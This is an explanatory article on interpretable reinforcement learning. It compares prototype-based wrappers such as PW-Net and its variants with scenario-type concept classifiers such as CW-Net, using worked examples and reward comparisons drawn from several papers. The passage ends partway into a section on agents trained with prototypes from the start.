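# Explaining reinforcement learning agents by prototypes, by scenario types, or by both

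## Two ways to make an agent's decision readable

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on making trained agents' decisions understandable to people. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as playing a game, moving a robot arm or driving a car. Many agents run on deep neural networks, and an engineer who inspects one finds a very large number of weights but no explanation of the agent's decisions.

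*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test that shows the difficulty. Motional, a robotaxi developer, was testing an experimental planner (the software that chooses the car's path) with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator reasonably assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. A readable module inside the planner indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, although no vehicle was there.

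A readable system could explain its decision to the operator in two ways. It could show a recorded scene, such as a line of cars waiting at a junction, with a message that the present situation looks like that one and that the right action there was to brake. Researchers call the stored scene a prototype. Or it could show the name of a category, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The named category is a scenario type, and the Motional car had a display of this kind.

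Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built one system of each kind, with different colleagues. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which chooses actions by similarity to prototypes. Kenny, Shah and a team from Motional described the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), the module from the cone episode, in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

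### Inside a trained agent

A policy is the function that turns the situation an agent observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a number that rises when things go well (points in a game, distance covered on a track). The agent learns its policy by trying actions and adjusting the policy to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with many layers.

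It helps to cut that network into two parts. The larger part is the encoder, which takes in the situation *s*, for instance a camera image, and turns it into a list of numbers *z*, the latent vector. The final layer then turns the latent vector into an action. In the simplest case:

*z* = *f*(*s*) and *a* = *Wz*

Here *f* is the encoder, *W* is a table of weights, and *a* is a list with one score for each possible action. The second step is simple arithmetic, since each score is a weighted sum of the entries in *z*. But the agent is a black box because nobody gave those entries a meaning. "Entry 41 was high" may be a true account of why a car braked, but it is of no use to the person in the driver's seat.

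A wrapper keeps the trained encoder unchanged and replaces the final layer with a small module whose intermediate values a person can read. In PW-Net, these values are similarities to prototypes. The code notes, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, give the example of a driving agent with prototypes for turning right, turning left, accelerating and braking. Small networks transform the latent vector and compare it with each prototype. If the current state resembles "turning left" and "accelerating", those two similarities are high, and a table of weights that the designers fixed beforehand converts them into the action.

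CW-Net produces readable scores for scenario types. MIT News, in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describes it as a concept classifier, a network that learns to detect human-readable properties in its input. The researchers place it in the middle of the planner, so the planner's last part has to use the concepts to score possible driving plans.

A wrapper is practical because a developer can add it to an agent that already works instead of training a new one, though it leaves the encoder as opaque as before. In the cone episode, the wrapper could show that the scene had registered as "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why the encoder had produced such a latent vector from an empty stretch of road.

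### Explanations inside the decision and beside it

Some explanations of a decision are unrelated to how it was made. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) separates two approaches. One is to generate decisions while considering how well a person could understand them, which researchers often call interpretability. The other is to explain decisions to people explicitly. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) draws a related distinction between transparency, which is an account of how a system reached its answer, and justification, which is an account of why the answer is a good one and can be supplied by the system afterward.

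Keane and Kenny wrote about a form of after-the-fact explanation called the "twin system", in which an opaque neural network makes the predictions and a separate, readable program explains them. For example, a network might predict house prices accurately without showing how it reached them. Its twin holds the same set of past sales. An engineer extracts from the network a measure of how much each feature (size, location, number of rooms) counts, and the twin uses those weights to find the most similar houses in the data. The user sees the predicted price and a few comparable houses that sold for about as much.

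This can be a good explanation, but its quality depends on conditions that the user cannot check from the screen. Keane and Kenny list several, including that the extracted weights closely match what the network computes. If they don't, the comparable houses are still real houses with real prices, and the explanation still looks convincing. The twin has no effect on the price the network produces.

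A wrapper removes that gap because it computes the action from the same numbers that the person reads. Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful" for this reason, and Tomov contrasts it with systems that describe a car's behaviour in fluent natural language that people can understand but that may not be accurate. Such a system could plausibly produce the sentence "the car stopped because of the cone", which is what the operator believed.

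The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, though, not the labels. A score named "approaching stopped vehicle" may also carry information that its name does not convey, a problem researchers call leakage, and the planner would still use that information. The guarantee also applies only to the agent with the wrapper in place. The wrapper explains the original black box only to the extent that the wrapped agent and the black box agree, and MIT News notes that the researchers designed CW-Net to mimic the decisions of existing planners.

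### Where the example-based answer comes from

The idea of answering "why?" with a past example is much older than deep learning. It comes from case-based reasoning, which Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what one knows about it. In their first example, a patient's symptoms remind a physician of another patient from two weeks before, and the physician uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to work out the present ones. They trace the field to Roger Schank's work on memory at Yale, published in 1982. They say the first case-based reasoner may have been CYRUS, a system by Schank's colleague Janet Kolodner that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

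The competing approach at the time was to chain general rules together. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, argued that cases had an advantage with users. A rule-based system can justify its conclusion only by citing rules that the user may not understand or accept, and a neural network in 1996 could not justify its conclusion at all. A case-based system can show the user the actual earlier case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, later combined case-based reasoning with neural networks by building a network that classifies by comparison with prototypes, and PW-Net applies the same principle to agents that act. However, Keane and Kenny, who favour the case-based approach, concede that researchers have not always tested its supposedly natural transparency on people.

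PW-Net adopts only part of the older case-based reasoning method. A full case-based reasoner retrieves a past case, adapts its solution to the new problem and stores the result as a new case. PW-Net just compares the present state with a fixed set of prototypes. This makes it closer to what Aamodt and Plaza call exemplar-based reasoning, in which the answer is the class of the most similar past case, except that PW-Net can blend several similarities into one action.

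### Prototype, exemplar and type

The word "prototype" can mislead readers who come to this work from psychology, where it means the central tendency of a category. A prototype bird, in that sense, is an abstract bird with all the most typical features of birds, and it need not match any bird that anyone has seen. The individual birds a person remembers are called exemplars. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* describes the long dispute over whether people rely on prototypes or exemplars when they sort new things into categories.

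In the literature on readable agents, a prototype is usually one real training example, which a psychologist would call an exemplar. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, an algorithm selects situations from recordings of the agent's own behaviour to serve as prototypes. In PW-Net, too, a prototype is a particular stored situation that a person can look at.

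"Type" also has a different meaning in research on agents that model other agents. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes type-based reasoning, in which each type is a complete model of how another agent might behave, with a probability for every action it could take. A poker program might have one model of a cautious opponent and one of a reckless opponent, and start with a prior probability for each. Each time the opponent acts, the program raises the probability of the model that better predicted the action, then plans its own moves accordingly. These types classify opponents by their behaviour, whereas a scenario type such as "approaching stopped vehicle" classifies the car's own situation.

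The distinction between a prototype and a scenario type is not entirely sharp. PW-Net's prototype for braking is a single scene, but the designers chose it to represent braking in general, so it also implies a category. The two systems differ in how they decide whether a new situation belongs to a category. PW-Net measures how close the situation is to the stored scene, while CW-Net applies a boundary it learned from a very large number of labelled scenes, none of which represents the rest.

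### The proposal to use both

In the CW-Net preprint, Kenny, Shah and their colleagues argued that reasoning over types adds robustness and shows which training data matter for a decision, but loses some of the benefits of prototypes. For future work, they suggested that machines able to reason over both might explain their decisions better and remain flexible. Neither PW-Net nor CW-Net reasons over both.

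Similarity to a single recorded scene can depend on incidental details, such as the weather, a parked van or the colour of the road surface. A category learned from many varied scenes may be more robust because it can average these details out.

The claim about training data is less obvious, since a prototype is itself a piece of training data and is more specific than any category. The argument is strongest for engineers. If "approaching stopped vehicle" keeps registering on an empty road, an engineer knows which labelled part of the data to search for the fault. One stored scene would give the engineer something concrete to examine but would not show how the many other scenes had shaped the planner.

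The older literature on cases suggests that explaining by scenario type may give up two advantages of explaining by example. The first is the evidence itself. A driver who sees the words "approaching stopped vehicle" above an empty road learns what the planner has registered, but has nothing to compare the road with. A stored scene might have made the mistake understandable if it showed, for example, a similar bend with a car parked just beyond it. The second advantage is ease of revision. Leake pointed out that a user may be able to add a missing case to a case library without an expert's help. A new scenario type needs a definition, labels and further training. PW-Net would be harder to revise than a case library because its prototypes come with trained components around them, but replacing an example is still less work than teaching a network a new category.

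Miller adds a reason to doubt that a category name alone will satisfy people. He reports, from research in philosophy and psychology, that a statistical generalisation explains an event poorly unless it comes with a cause for the generalisation. This objection applies only partly to CW-Net, because the type score is a cause of the plan that the car follows. It still applies when the driver asks why the road was classified as that type.

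PW-Net and CW-Net have been applied to agents trained in different ways, which complicates any comparison between them. The demonstrations in the PW-Net code use agents that learned by trial and error to play a car-racing game and the video game *Pong*. Motional trained the planner inside CW-Net by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recordings of human driving to infer a reward under which the humans' choices score well. The planner then scores candidate plans by that reward and picks the best. A difference in how well people understand PW-Net and CW-Net could therefore come from the agents and their tasks as much as from the choice between prototypes and scenario types.

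## How a policy decides by similarity to stored situations

PW-Net starts from an agent that already performs its task. In the car-racing demonstration, that agent is an open-source network by Jinay Jain that takes in raw images of the track and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. It learned by being rewarded for driving round the track as fast as possible without leaving the road. Kenny and colleagues kept the agent's encoder and replaced its last layer.

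### From the latent vector to an action

The agents in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* have a latent vector *z* with on the order of 100 unlabelled entries, and the original last layer computes each action score as a weighted sum of them.

PW-Net also ends in a weighted sum, but it adds up a few similarities to prototypes. The designers pick the prototypes, four in the case of the racing car, before any training. When the agent meets a new situation *s*, the calculation has four steps:

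1. The encoder produces the latent vector: *z* = *f*(*s*).
2. A small network called a projection transforms *z* separately for each prototype: *z*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢⱼ(*z*). Here *i* is the action and *j* is the prototype, since one action can have several.
3. The program measures the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between *z*ᵢⱼ and the prototype's own list of numbers, *p*ᵢⱼ, and converts it into a similarity: sim = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant.
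4. The program multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight and adds up the results for each action: *a*ᵢ = *W*′ᵢ₁ simᵢ₁ + *W*′ᵢ₂ simᵢ₂ + …

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco explain in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* that the similarity formula comes from ProtoPNet, an earlier image classifier that compares patches of a picture with prototypes. Their paper restates PW-Net to extend it.

A prototype exists both as a stored situation, which a person can look at, and as the list *p*ᵢⱼ, which the program uses in the comparison. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the PW-Net design to a solar plant with a battery and a hydrogen store, and sets out line by line how the program gets the list from the situation. The stored situation *s*ᵢⱼ goes through the same encoder *f* and projection *h*ᵢⱼ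 as the present one, so *p*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢⱼ(*f*(*s*ᵢⱼ)). These numbers stay fixed after training, and the program saves them for later use.

The projections determine which differences between situations affect the similarity. For example, a latent vector might have two entries, one that rises with the sharpness of the bend ahead and one that rises with the darkness of the road surface. The braking prototype is (0.9, 0.2) and the present situation is (0.8, 0.9), so the bends are almost equally sharp but the road is much darker now. Without a projection, the distance between the two is about 0.71, which gives a similarity of 1.10 with ε at 0.0001. A projection that keeps the first entry and drops the second cuts the distance to 0.1 and raises the similarity to 4.61. The projection for accelerating is a separate network and can keep different information.

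Borzillo and colleagues describe each projection as a single linear layer, which can stretch, mix or drop entries of the latent vector. In the code notes on Ecosyste.ms, however, the projections are multi-layer networks, which can reshape the vector more freely.

The weights *W*′ stay fixed for readability. Xiong and colleagues explain that training might otherwise tie one prototype to several actions that nobody intended. The scene labelled "turn left" might then also add to braking and subtract from acceleration, so users could no longer tell from the label what the prototype did.

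### A worked example

For example, a car might have two actions, accelerate and brake. Each has one prototype and a weight of 1, and ε is 0.0001. The car takes the action with the higher value.

With these settings, an exact match scores about 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000. The score falls steeply over short distances, then flattens towards zero without becoming negative. The constant ε only limits the maximum score, which would otherwise be infinite for an exact match. Xiong and colleagues set ε to 0.00001, which puts the maximum at about 11.5.

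Suppose the car is on a straight road, at a distance of 0.1 from the accelerating prototype and 2 from the braking prototype. Its similarity to the accelerating prototype is log(1.01 / 0.0101), or about 4.61. Its similarity to the braking prototype is log(5 / 4.0001), or about 0.22, so the car accelerates. The table continues the example as the car enters a bend, using invented distances.

| Situation | Distance to "accelerate" | Distance to "brake" | Similarity to "accelerate" | Similarity to "brake" | Action |
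|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.61 | 0.22 | Accelerate |
| Bend comes into view | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.37 | Accelerate |
| Bend is near | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | Accelerate |
| Bend is nearer | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Brake |
| Car enters the bend | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 4.61 | Brake |

On the straight, a user would see the stored picture of an open road with a high score beside it, and the braking picture with a score close to zero. When the bend comes into view, the car is still accelerating, but the open-road score has already fallen by more than two thirds. Near the bend, both scores are low and almost equal. The policy switches to braking where the two distances are equal, at 1.05 each, and both similarities are about 0.65. After that, the braking picture has the higher score, which keeps rising as the car enters the bend.

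The user therefore learns more from the scores than from the winning picture. Suppose the car meets a situation unlike either prototype, at distances of 10 and 11. The similarities are about 0.010 and 0.008, and the car accelerates. A display with only the winning picture would look the same as it did on the straight road, although the new situation barely resembles that picture.

A designer could also shift the point at which the car changes its action. Doubling the braking weight after training would make the car in the table start to brake at a distance of about 0.8 from the accelerating prototype instead of 1.05. Doubling it before training might have little effect, since the projections would adapt to the new weight while learning to copy the original agent.

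Many agents adjust one or more controls by degrees instead of choosing one action from a list. The racing car can steer and brake at once, and the similarities set how strongly it does each. The battery in the energy system has one control, positive for charging and negative for discharging. Xiong and colleagues gave this control two prototypes, with a weight of +1 for charging and −1 for discharging, so the command is the similarity to the charging situation minus the similarity to the discharging one. At a distance of 0.1 from the charging situation and 2 from the discharging one, the command is about 4.4. This is a strong command to charge, though the room left in the battery limits how much power it can take. As the situation moves away from the charging prototype and toward the discharging one, the command falls to zero, where the battery is idle, and then turns negative.

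### Training by imitation

Training changes only the projections and leaves the encoder, the stored situations and the weights fixed. An engineer first runs the original agent in its environment and records many situations, each with the action the agent took. The training program then puts each recorded situation through the wrapper, compares the wrapper's action with the recorded one, and adjusts the projections to reduce the difference. This is called distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The wrapper gets no reward from the environment during this stage. Training is also quick, and in *Principal Prototype Analysis* ten passes over the recorded data were enough.

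This procedure affects what a similarity score means. Suppose the original agent braked in some recorded situation, but the wrapper gives that situation a low similarity to the braking prototype. Since the prototype's picture and the weight are fixed, the training program can adjust the braking projection so that the situation lands closer to the prototype, or adjust other projections so that rival actions score lower. Over many examples, this should bring the situations in which the agent braked close to the braking prototype, whatever they look like on screen. A high score then means roughly "this agent brakes in situations like this", whether or not a person would find the two scenes alike.

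The projection also helps explain how a single stored scene can represent a whole action. A racing car brakes on left and right bends and on wide and narrow roads, and the projection can place all of these situations near one stored scene.

PW-Net copies the original agent closely but not exactly. For the racing agent, Borzillo and colleagues measured a mean squared difference of 0.06 between PW-Net's actions and the original's, compared with 343.80 for a variant that learned its own prototypes and weights. In *Pong*, PW-Net picked the same action as the original agent 88.93% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, because the game's six actions only move the paddle up or down. Still, PW-Net's explanations in *Pong* will sometimes be for moves that the original agent would not have made.

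Researchers disagree about how much of a fault this is. Xiong and colleagues sought some divergence because they wanted the wrapper to settle on a new policy shaped by human prototypes. *Principal Prototype Analysis* goes further, claiming that prototypes can sometimes help the wrapper generalise better than the agent it copies. The rewards below provide little evidence for that claim.

Imitation also requires a good existing agent, and the wrapper can inherit that agent's biases, as Borzillo and colleagues acknowledge. A newer system, ProtoSAC, presented in *This State Looks Like That*, avoids both problems by building prototypes into the agent from the start of training. It matched a standard black-box agent on eight continuous control tasks.

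### What the wrapper costs in performance

Kenny and colleagues state in their abstract that PW-Net performs no worse than black-box models. *Principal Prototype Analysis* reports rewards on six simulated tasks that can be used to check this claim. The number after each ± is the spread over repeated runs.

| Task | PW-Net | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.72 ± 0.34 | 219.56 ± 0.85 |
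| Pong | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 12.07 ± 0.39 |
| Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot walks) | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
| Lunar Lander (a spacecraft lands) | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |
| Acrobot (a jointed arm swings itself up) | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 |
| Humanoid Standup (a human figure gets up) | 74,980 ± 817 | 74,931 ± 838 |

The PW-Net figures for Car Racing and *Pong* come from Kenny and colleagues' original paper. The 2026 paper reused them because its researchers could not faithfully reproduce prototypes that came from a survey of people. They reran the black-box agents, so the two columns in the first two rows come from different experiments. For the other four tasks, they ran both PW-Net and the black-box agents.

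The claim holds up well for Car Racing, where Borzillo and colleagues also found nearly equal rewards, 218.57 for PW-Net and 218.41 for the black box. In Lunar Lander, Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, PW-Net scores slightly higher, but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so these results are weak evidence that it generalises better.

*Pong* fits the claim less well. The agent gains reward when it scores and loses reward when its opponent does, so the reward is roughly its winning margin. PW-Net's margin is about a tenth smaller than the black box's. Borzillo and colleagues report 10.72 for PW-Net and 11.94 for the black box, but they probably carried over the PW-Net result from the original paper, since both the figure and its spread of 0.26 match the original to the second decimal place. If so, the *Pong* result for PW-Net comes from only one set of runs.

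The largest loss appears in the energy study by Xiong and colleagues, in which the agent earns money by storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. They tested four versions of the task. In the version with both the battery and the hydrogen store, and with the costs of wear and operation included, the wrapper earned 7.43 against 12.42 for the black box, a loss of 40%. This result is uncertain because the wrapper's average had a standard error of 3.25 over five trials. Without these costs, the same equipment earned 23.63 with the wrapper and 24.44 with the black box. The wrapper also stayed close to the black box with the battery alone (15.69 against 14.70) and with the hydrogen store alone (7.48 against 7.66). The gap may arise because costs make the best action depend on finer distinctions, such as whether the fuel cell is already running, and four prototypes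 may be too few to capture them.

The racing and energy studies also tested a variant with one shared projection instead of separate ones, and it did much worse. In Borzillo and colleagues' racing test, its reward was 112.05, about half that of PW-Net, and in the most complex energy case it made very large losses. But this variant also learned its prototypes and, in the racing test, its weights, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the drop in performance came from sharing a projection.

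### What choosing by hand assumes

A designer who picks prototypes by hand must be able to understand a situation by looking at it. This is easy in *Car Racing*, because anyone can recognise a left-hand bend in a picture of a road. *Pong* is a little harder, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the agent takes in several consecutive frames at once. Borzillo and colleagues therefore used four frames to describe each *Pong* prototype.

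A prototype can be easy to understand without being a picture. In the energy system, a situation is a short list of readings, and Xiong and colleagues designed four prototypes that an electricity trader would understand at once. The prototype for charging the battery has a low price, ample solar output and an empty battery. The one for discharging has a high price, little sun and a full battery. These lists are readable because they contain only a few numbers, each with an everyday meaning.

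Choosing prototypes by hand also assumes that a few per action are enough. This is plausible for performance, because the projections can map varied situations close to one prototype. *Principal Prototype Analysis* tests the effect of adding more, though with prototypes selected by an algorithm. In Bipedal Walker, the reward rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off. In Pong, it rose at first and then fell, which the researchers attribute to noise in the encoding of raw pixels.

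A policy may have enough prototypes to earn a good reward but too few to explain its actions well. For example, if the only braking prototype shows a bend, the wrapper can correctly brake for an obstacle on a straight road but show the user a picture of a bend. The design allows a second braking prototype for obstacles, but someone has to think of it, find an example and set its weight. Each added prototype also gives the user one more picture to compare.

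Both assumptions fail in Humanoid Standup. The agent receives many physical readings from a simulated human body and controls it through 17 continuous outputs. If each output needed one prototype for each direction, as in the battery task, the designer would have to find 34. Interpreting those prototypes is a bigger problem than their number. A simulator can draw the body at any moment, but a drawing of a half-risen figure doesn't show why that moment should be the prototype for turning a particular joint. Getting up depends on many joints moving together, and few people could say what any one joint should do.

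*Principal Prototype Analysis* describes substitutes for tasks like this. For Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander, the researchers wrote down an idealised action, with one control at 1 or −1 and all the others at 0, and searched the recordings for the closest match. The result is a real situation, but nobody has to understand it to select it. For Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, they used class means, averages over all the situations in which the agent mainly used the same control. Such an average may not match any posture the body was ever in.

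The wrapper with averaged prototypes still earned as much reward in Humanoid Standup as the black-box agent. A matching reward therefore doesn't show that the prototypes are meaningful to people. The projections can learn to imitate the original agent using reference points that no one could interpret, and computing actions from similarity to those points works just as well.

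## Where the prototypes come from

When no person chooses the prototypes, an algorithm has to find points that the wrapper can use and that also correspond to something a user can look at. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, addresses only the first requirement. It adjusts the numbers that make up a prototype in whatever direction reduces the error. The prototype can therefore end up at a point in the latent space that matches no real situation, which leaves no picture to show the user.

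### Replacing learned vectors with real situations

The classifier that Li, Liu and colleagues built in 2017 used a decoder, a second network that turns a prototype's list of numbers back into a picture, so the user has to trust the decoder as well. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which replaces the decoder with a search. The training program finds the real example closest to the learned vector and overwrites the vector with that example's numbers. ProtoPNet accepts only an example of the same class, so a sparrow prototype always comes from a picture of a sparrow. As *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) explains, anyone can then trace the prototype back to a piece of training data. Researchers call the overwriting step prototype projection, though it is unrelated to the projection networks inside PW-Net.

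Replacing a learned prototype with the nearest recorded situation changes the similarities that the network's weights were trained on. Suppose training has placed a braking prototype at (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest recorded situation is at (0.6, 0.4). A new situation at (0.4, 0.5) is 0.1 from the learned prototype, which gives a similarity of 4.61 under PW-Net's formula. After the replacement, the distance is 0.22 and the similarity is 3.04. If this prototype alone controls the brake, the car brakes about a third less hard in the same situation, with the same weights. ProtoPNet retrains its last layer after the replacement, which can compensate for the change.

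### A pool that the actions share

Borzillo and colleagues brought this technique to PW-Net. Their Shared-PW-Net learns the prototypes and the final weights, which PW-Net's designers set by hand. It also lets several actions use the same prototype, an idea from the image classifier ProtoPool. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), a shared pool greatly reduces the number of prototypes a classifier needs. Sharing prototypes suits driving because a sharp bend is a reason both to steer and to brake.

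Training goes as follows:

1. For each action, the program collects the recorded situations in which the original agent took that action. In Car Racing, where the agent uses several controls at once, it collects the situations in which the agent used a control more strongly than average.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts each collection into two or three groups and finds the average of each group. These averages become the first prototypes in the pool.
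3. Each action has two or three slots, and each slot starts with a probability for every prototype in the pool. Over 30 passes through the data, the program sharpens the probabilities until each slot holds one prototype. A penalty discourages two slots of the same action from settling on the same one.
4. Meanwhile, the program adjusts the prototypes, the weights and a single projection network to imitate the original agent.
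5. After the first ten passes, the program overwrites every prototype with its nearest real example, and repeats this every second pass. The rest of the wrapper can therefore adapt to the replacements while training continues.

In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net earned a reward of 219.35, against 218.41 for the black-box agent. It drove just as well as the agent but copied its actions less exactly than PW-Net did, with a mean squared difference of 0.44 compared with PW-Net's 0.06. In Pong, Shared-PW-Net earned 13.03, against 11.94 for the black-box agent. However, 13.03 was the best result from eight configurations, which ranged from 11.84 to 13.03 and averaged 12.48, so most of the apparent lead may come from reporting only the best result.

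Starting from clusters helped most when the pool was small. With four prototypes, the Car Racing reward was 219.20 from a clustered start and 211.48 from a random one, and rewards from random starts varied much more between runs. With six prototypes and two slots per action, the rewards were nearly equal, at 219.35 from a clustered start and 219.05 from a random one. In *Pong*, the clustered start raised the reward in two of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other two.

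Sharing prototypes between actions can also make an explanation ambiguous. In a version of the learned pool with six prototypes, two scenes of right-hand bends served both steering and braking, and a scene associated with steering left also served acceleration. These combinations make sense on a racetrack, but a user who sees only the picture of a right-hand bend can't tell whether it is there because the car is steering, braking or both. PW-Net avoids this ambiguity because its hand-set weights tie each prototype to an action in advance. Shared-PW-Net needs to display its learned weights alongside the pictures to resolve it.

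### Finding the prototypes first

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Bodla Krishna Vamshi and Haizhao Yang, separates finding prototypes from training the wrapper. It assumes that an agent's situations occupy only part of the latent space. A racing car's situation varies in only a few ways, such as its speed and the shape of the road ahead, so its latent vectors should lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the latent space. Two points on different folds of that surface can be close in straight-line distance but represent quite different situations.

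The program first gives every recorded situation an action label. In *Pong*, where the agent picks one move at a time, the label is that move. For continuous controls, the label is the control that the agent used most strongly. The program ignores the sign of the command, so in *Bipedal Walker* a hard push on a joint gets the same label in either direction.

A small network then converts each latent vector into a list of 50 numbers. Training arranges these lists according to two losses, which are measures of error that the program tries to reduce. One loss preserves the local shape of the surface:

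*L* = Σ (δ(1 − *s*ᵢⱼ) − *d*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between situations *i* and *j* in the new space, and *s*ᵢⱼ is their similarity, measured on the manifold from 0 to 1. The constant δ is 2, so the loss is smallest when identical situations coincide and completely dissimilar ones are 2 apart.

To measure similarity, the program fits small flat patches to the surface. It takes a situation and its nearest neighbours, then adds further neighbours one at a time, keeping each one only if a three-dimensional patch can still reproduce the whole group with at least 90% quality. Similarity falls much more slowly along the patch than away from it. With settings from the paper's tests, a situation one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71 and a target distance of 0.59 in the loss. A situation one unit away at right angles to the patch has a similarity of 0.06 and a target distance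 of 1.88.

The other loss separates the actions. Each action has its own vector, and training pulls situations labeled with that action toward it and pushes the rest away. The pull and push are strongest for the situations that are most out of place. The printed formula has its signs reversed and would push situations away from their own action's vector. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since participants in the paper's user study rated the resulting Car Racing prototypes nearly as representative as hand-picked ones.

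After 200 passes, the program picks the real situation nearest to each action's vector as that action's prototype. It then freezes these prototypes inside PW-Net and trains the wrapper by imitation as usual. The table compares the resulting rewards with those of two other automatic methods. Trainable PW-Net learns its prototypes and the task together, and k-means uses the centres of clusters within each action as prototypes.

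| Task | Principal prototype analysis | Trainable PW-Net | K-means | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | −10.23 ± 2.20 | −1.56 ± 0.81 | 219.56 ± 0.85 |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | −19.47 ± 2.49 | 12.07 ± 0.39 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 197.85 ± 52.19 | −105.68 ± 0.54 | 312.32 ± 0.21 |
| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 131.01 ± 89.52 | −423.41 ± 97.85 | 214.75 ± 1.08 |

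Principal prototype analysis also matched the black box in Acrobot (−83.12 against −85.54) and Humanoid Standup (75,113 against 74,931). Automatic selection therefore did not noticeably reduce reward on any of the six tasks.

The *Pong* result is odd because the wrapper beat the agent it was copying by almost three points a game. Vamshi and Yang's claim that prototypes help a wrapper generalise could explain this. Or some of the wrapper's copying errors may happen to work well against the game's computer opponent. The paper reports rewards but not how often the wrapper and the original agent chose the same move, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

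It is unclear why k-means failed in *Pong*. A game ends at 21 points, so its average score of −19.47 means that the agent lost nearly every rally. Vamshi and Yang argue that averages are poor prototypes because outliers distort them and because one average can't represent an action that occurs in several distinct kinds of situation. But Shared-PW-Net starts from k-means averages and drives well. And in Humanoid Standup, PW-Net used a plain average for each action, which is k-means with a single cluster, and earned as much as the black box. The k-means baseline therefore probably differs from PW-Net in something besides its prototypes. The code notes on Ecosyste.ms list a separate k-means script among those for the 2023 paper, so the baseline may be designed differently, perhaps without trained projections.

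### Two scores for one name

The trainable PW-Net in the table and the shared-projection variant that Borzillo and colleagues tested are both labelled "PW-Net" with an asterisk. Yet the Car Racing score was 112.05 in Borzillo and colleagues' test and −10.23 in *Principal Prototype Analysis*. The game can't explain this 122-point gap, because both papers used Jain's racing agent and their scores for the unmodified agent are about one point apart. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because repeated runs varied little in either paper. In *Pong*, the two papers nearly agree, with scores of 8.85 and 8.64.

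The most likely reason is that the two papers use the same name for different networks. Borzillo and colleagues' version replaces its learned prototypes with real examples once, at the end of training. Vamshi and Yang describe a version that learns its prototypes through a clustering loss and a separation loss while it learns the task. They attribute this version to Kenny and colleagues, and the code notes support the attribution by including a script for it. Borzillo and colleagues mention neither loss. Neither paper compares the two versions side by side, so this explanation remains a guess.

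Those extra losses could plausibly do a lot of harm in Car Racing. A clustering loss draws all the braking situations together, but a driving agent has to distinguish situations that need light braking from those that need full braking. A separation loss pushes braking situations away from accelerating ones, although the moment before the car brakes is almost identical to the moment after. The harm might be smaller in *Pong* because the agent only has to choose a move, not how strongly to make it. Principal prototype analysis uses similar losses without this harm because it discards the rearranged space once it has picked the prototypes. PW-Net then trains new projections for imitation alone.

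The replacement step is another possible source of loss. Borzillo and colleagues built a second trainable variant that differed from the first only in replacing its prototypes repeatedly during training, on Shared-PW-Net's schedule, rather than only at the end. This cut the mean squared difference from the original agent's actions from 343.80 to 2.88, but the reward stayed at 111.97. Replacing the prototypes only at the end therefore made the copy much less accurate but did not cause the poor driving.

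Borzillo and colleagues conclude that Shared-PW-Net's slots and its clustered start are both essential, but their figures support this only for the slots, if at all. With six prototypes and two slots, Shared-PW-Net scored 219.05 from a random start, so most of the improvement over 112 must come from the slots or from some other difference between the networks.

### Agents that learn with prototypes from the start

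Wrappers need a finished agent to copy. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) gives two reasons to avoid copying. First, small differences between the copy and the original lead the copy into situations the original never encountered, and the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length. Second, a simple policy may need a different strategy, such as crawling where a large network would run.

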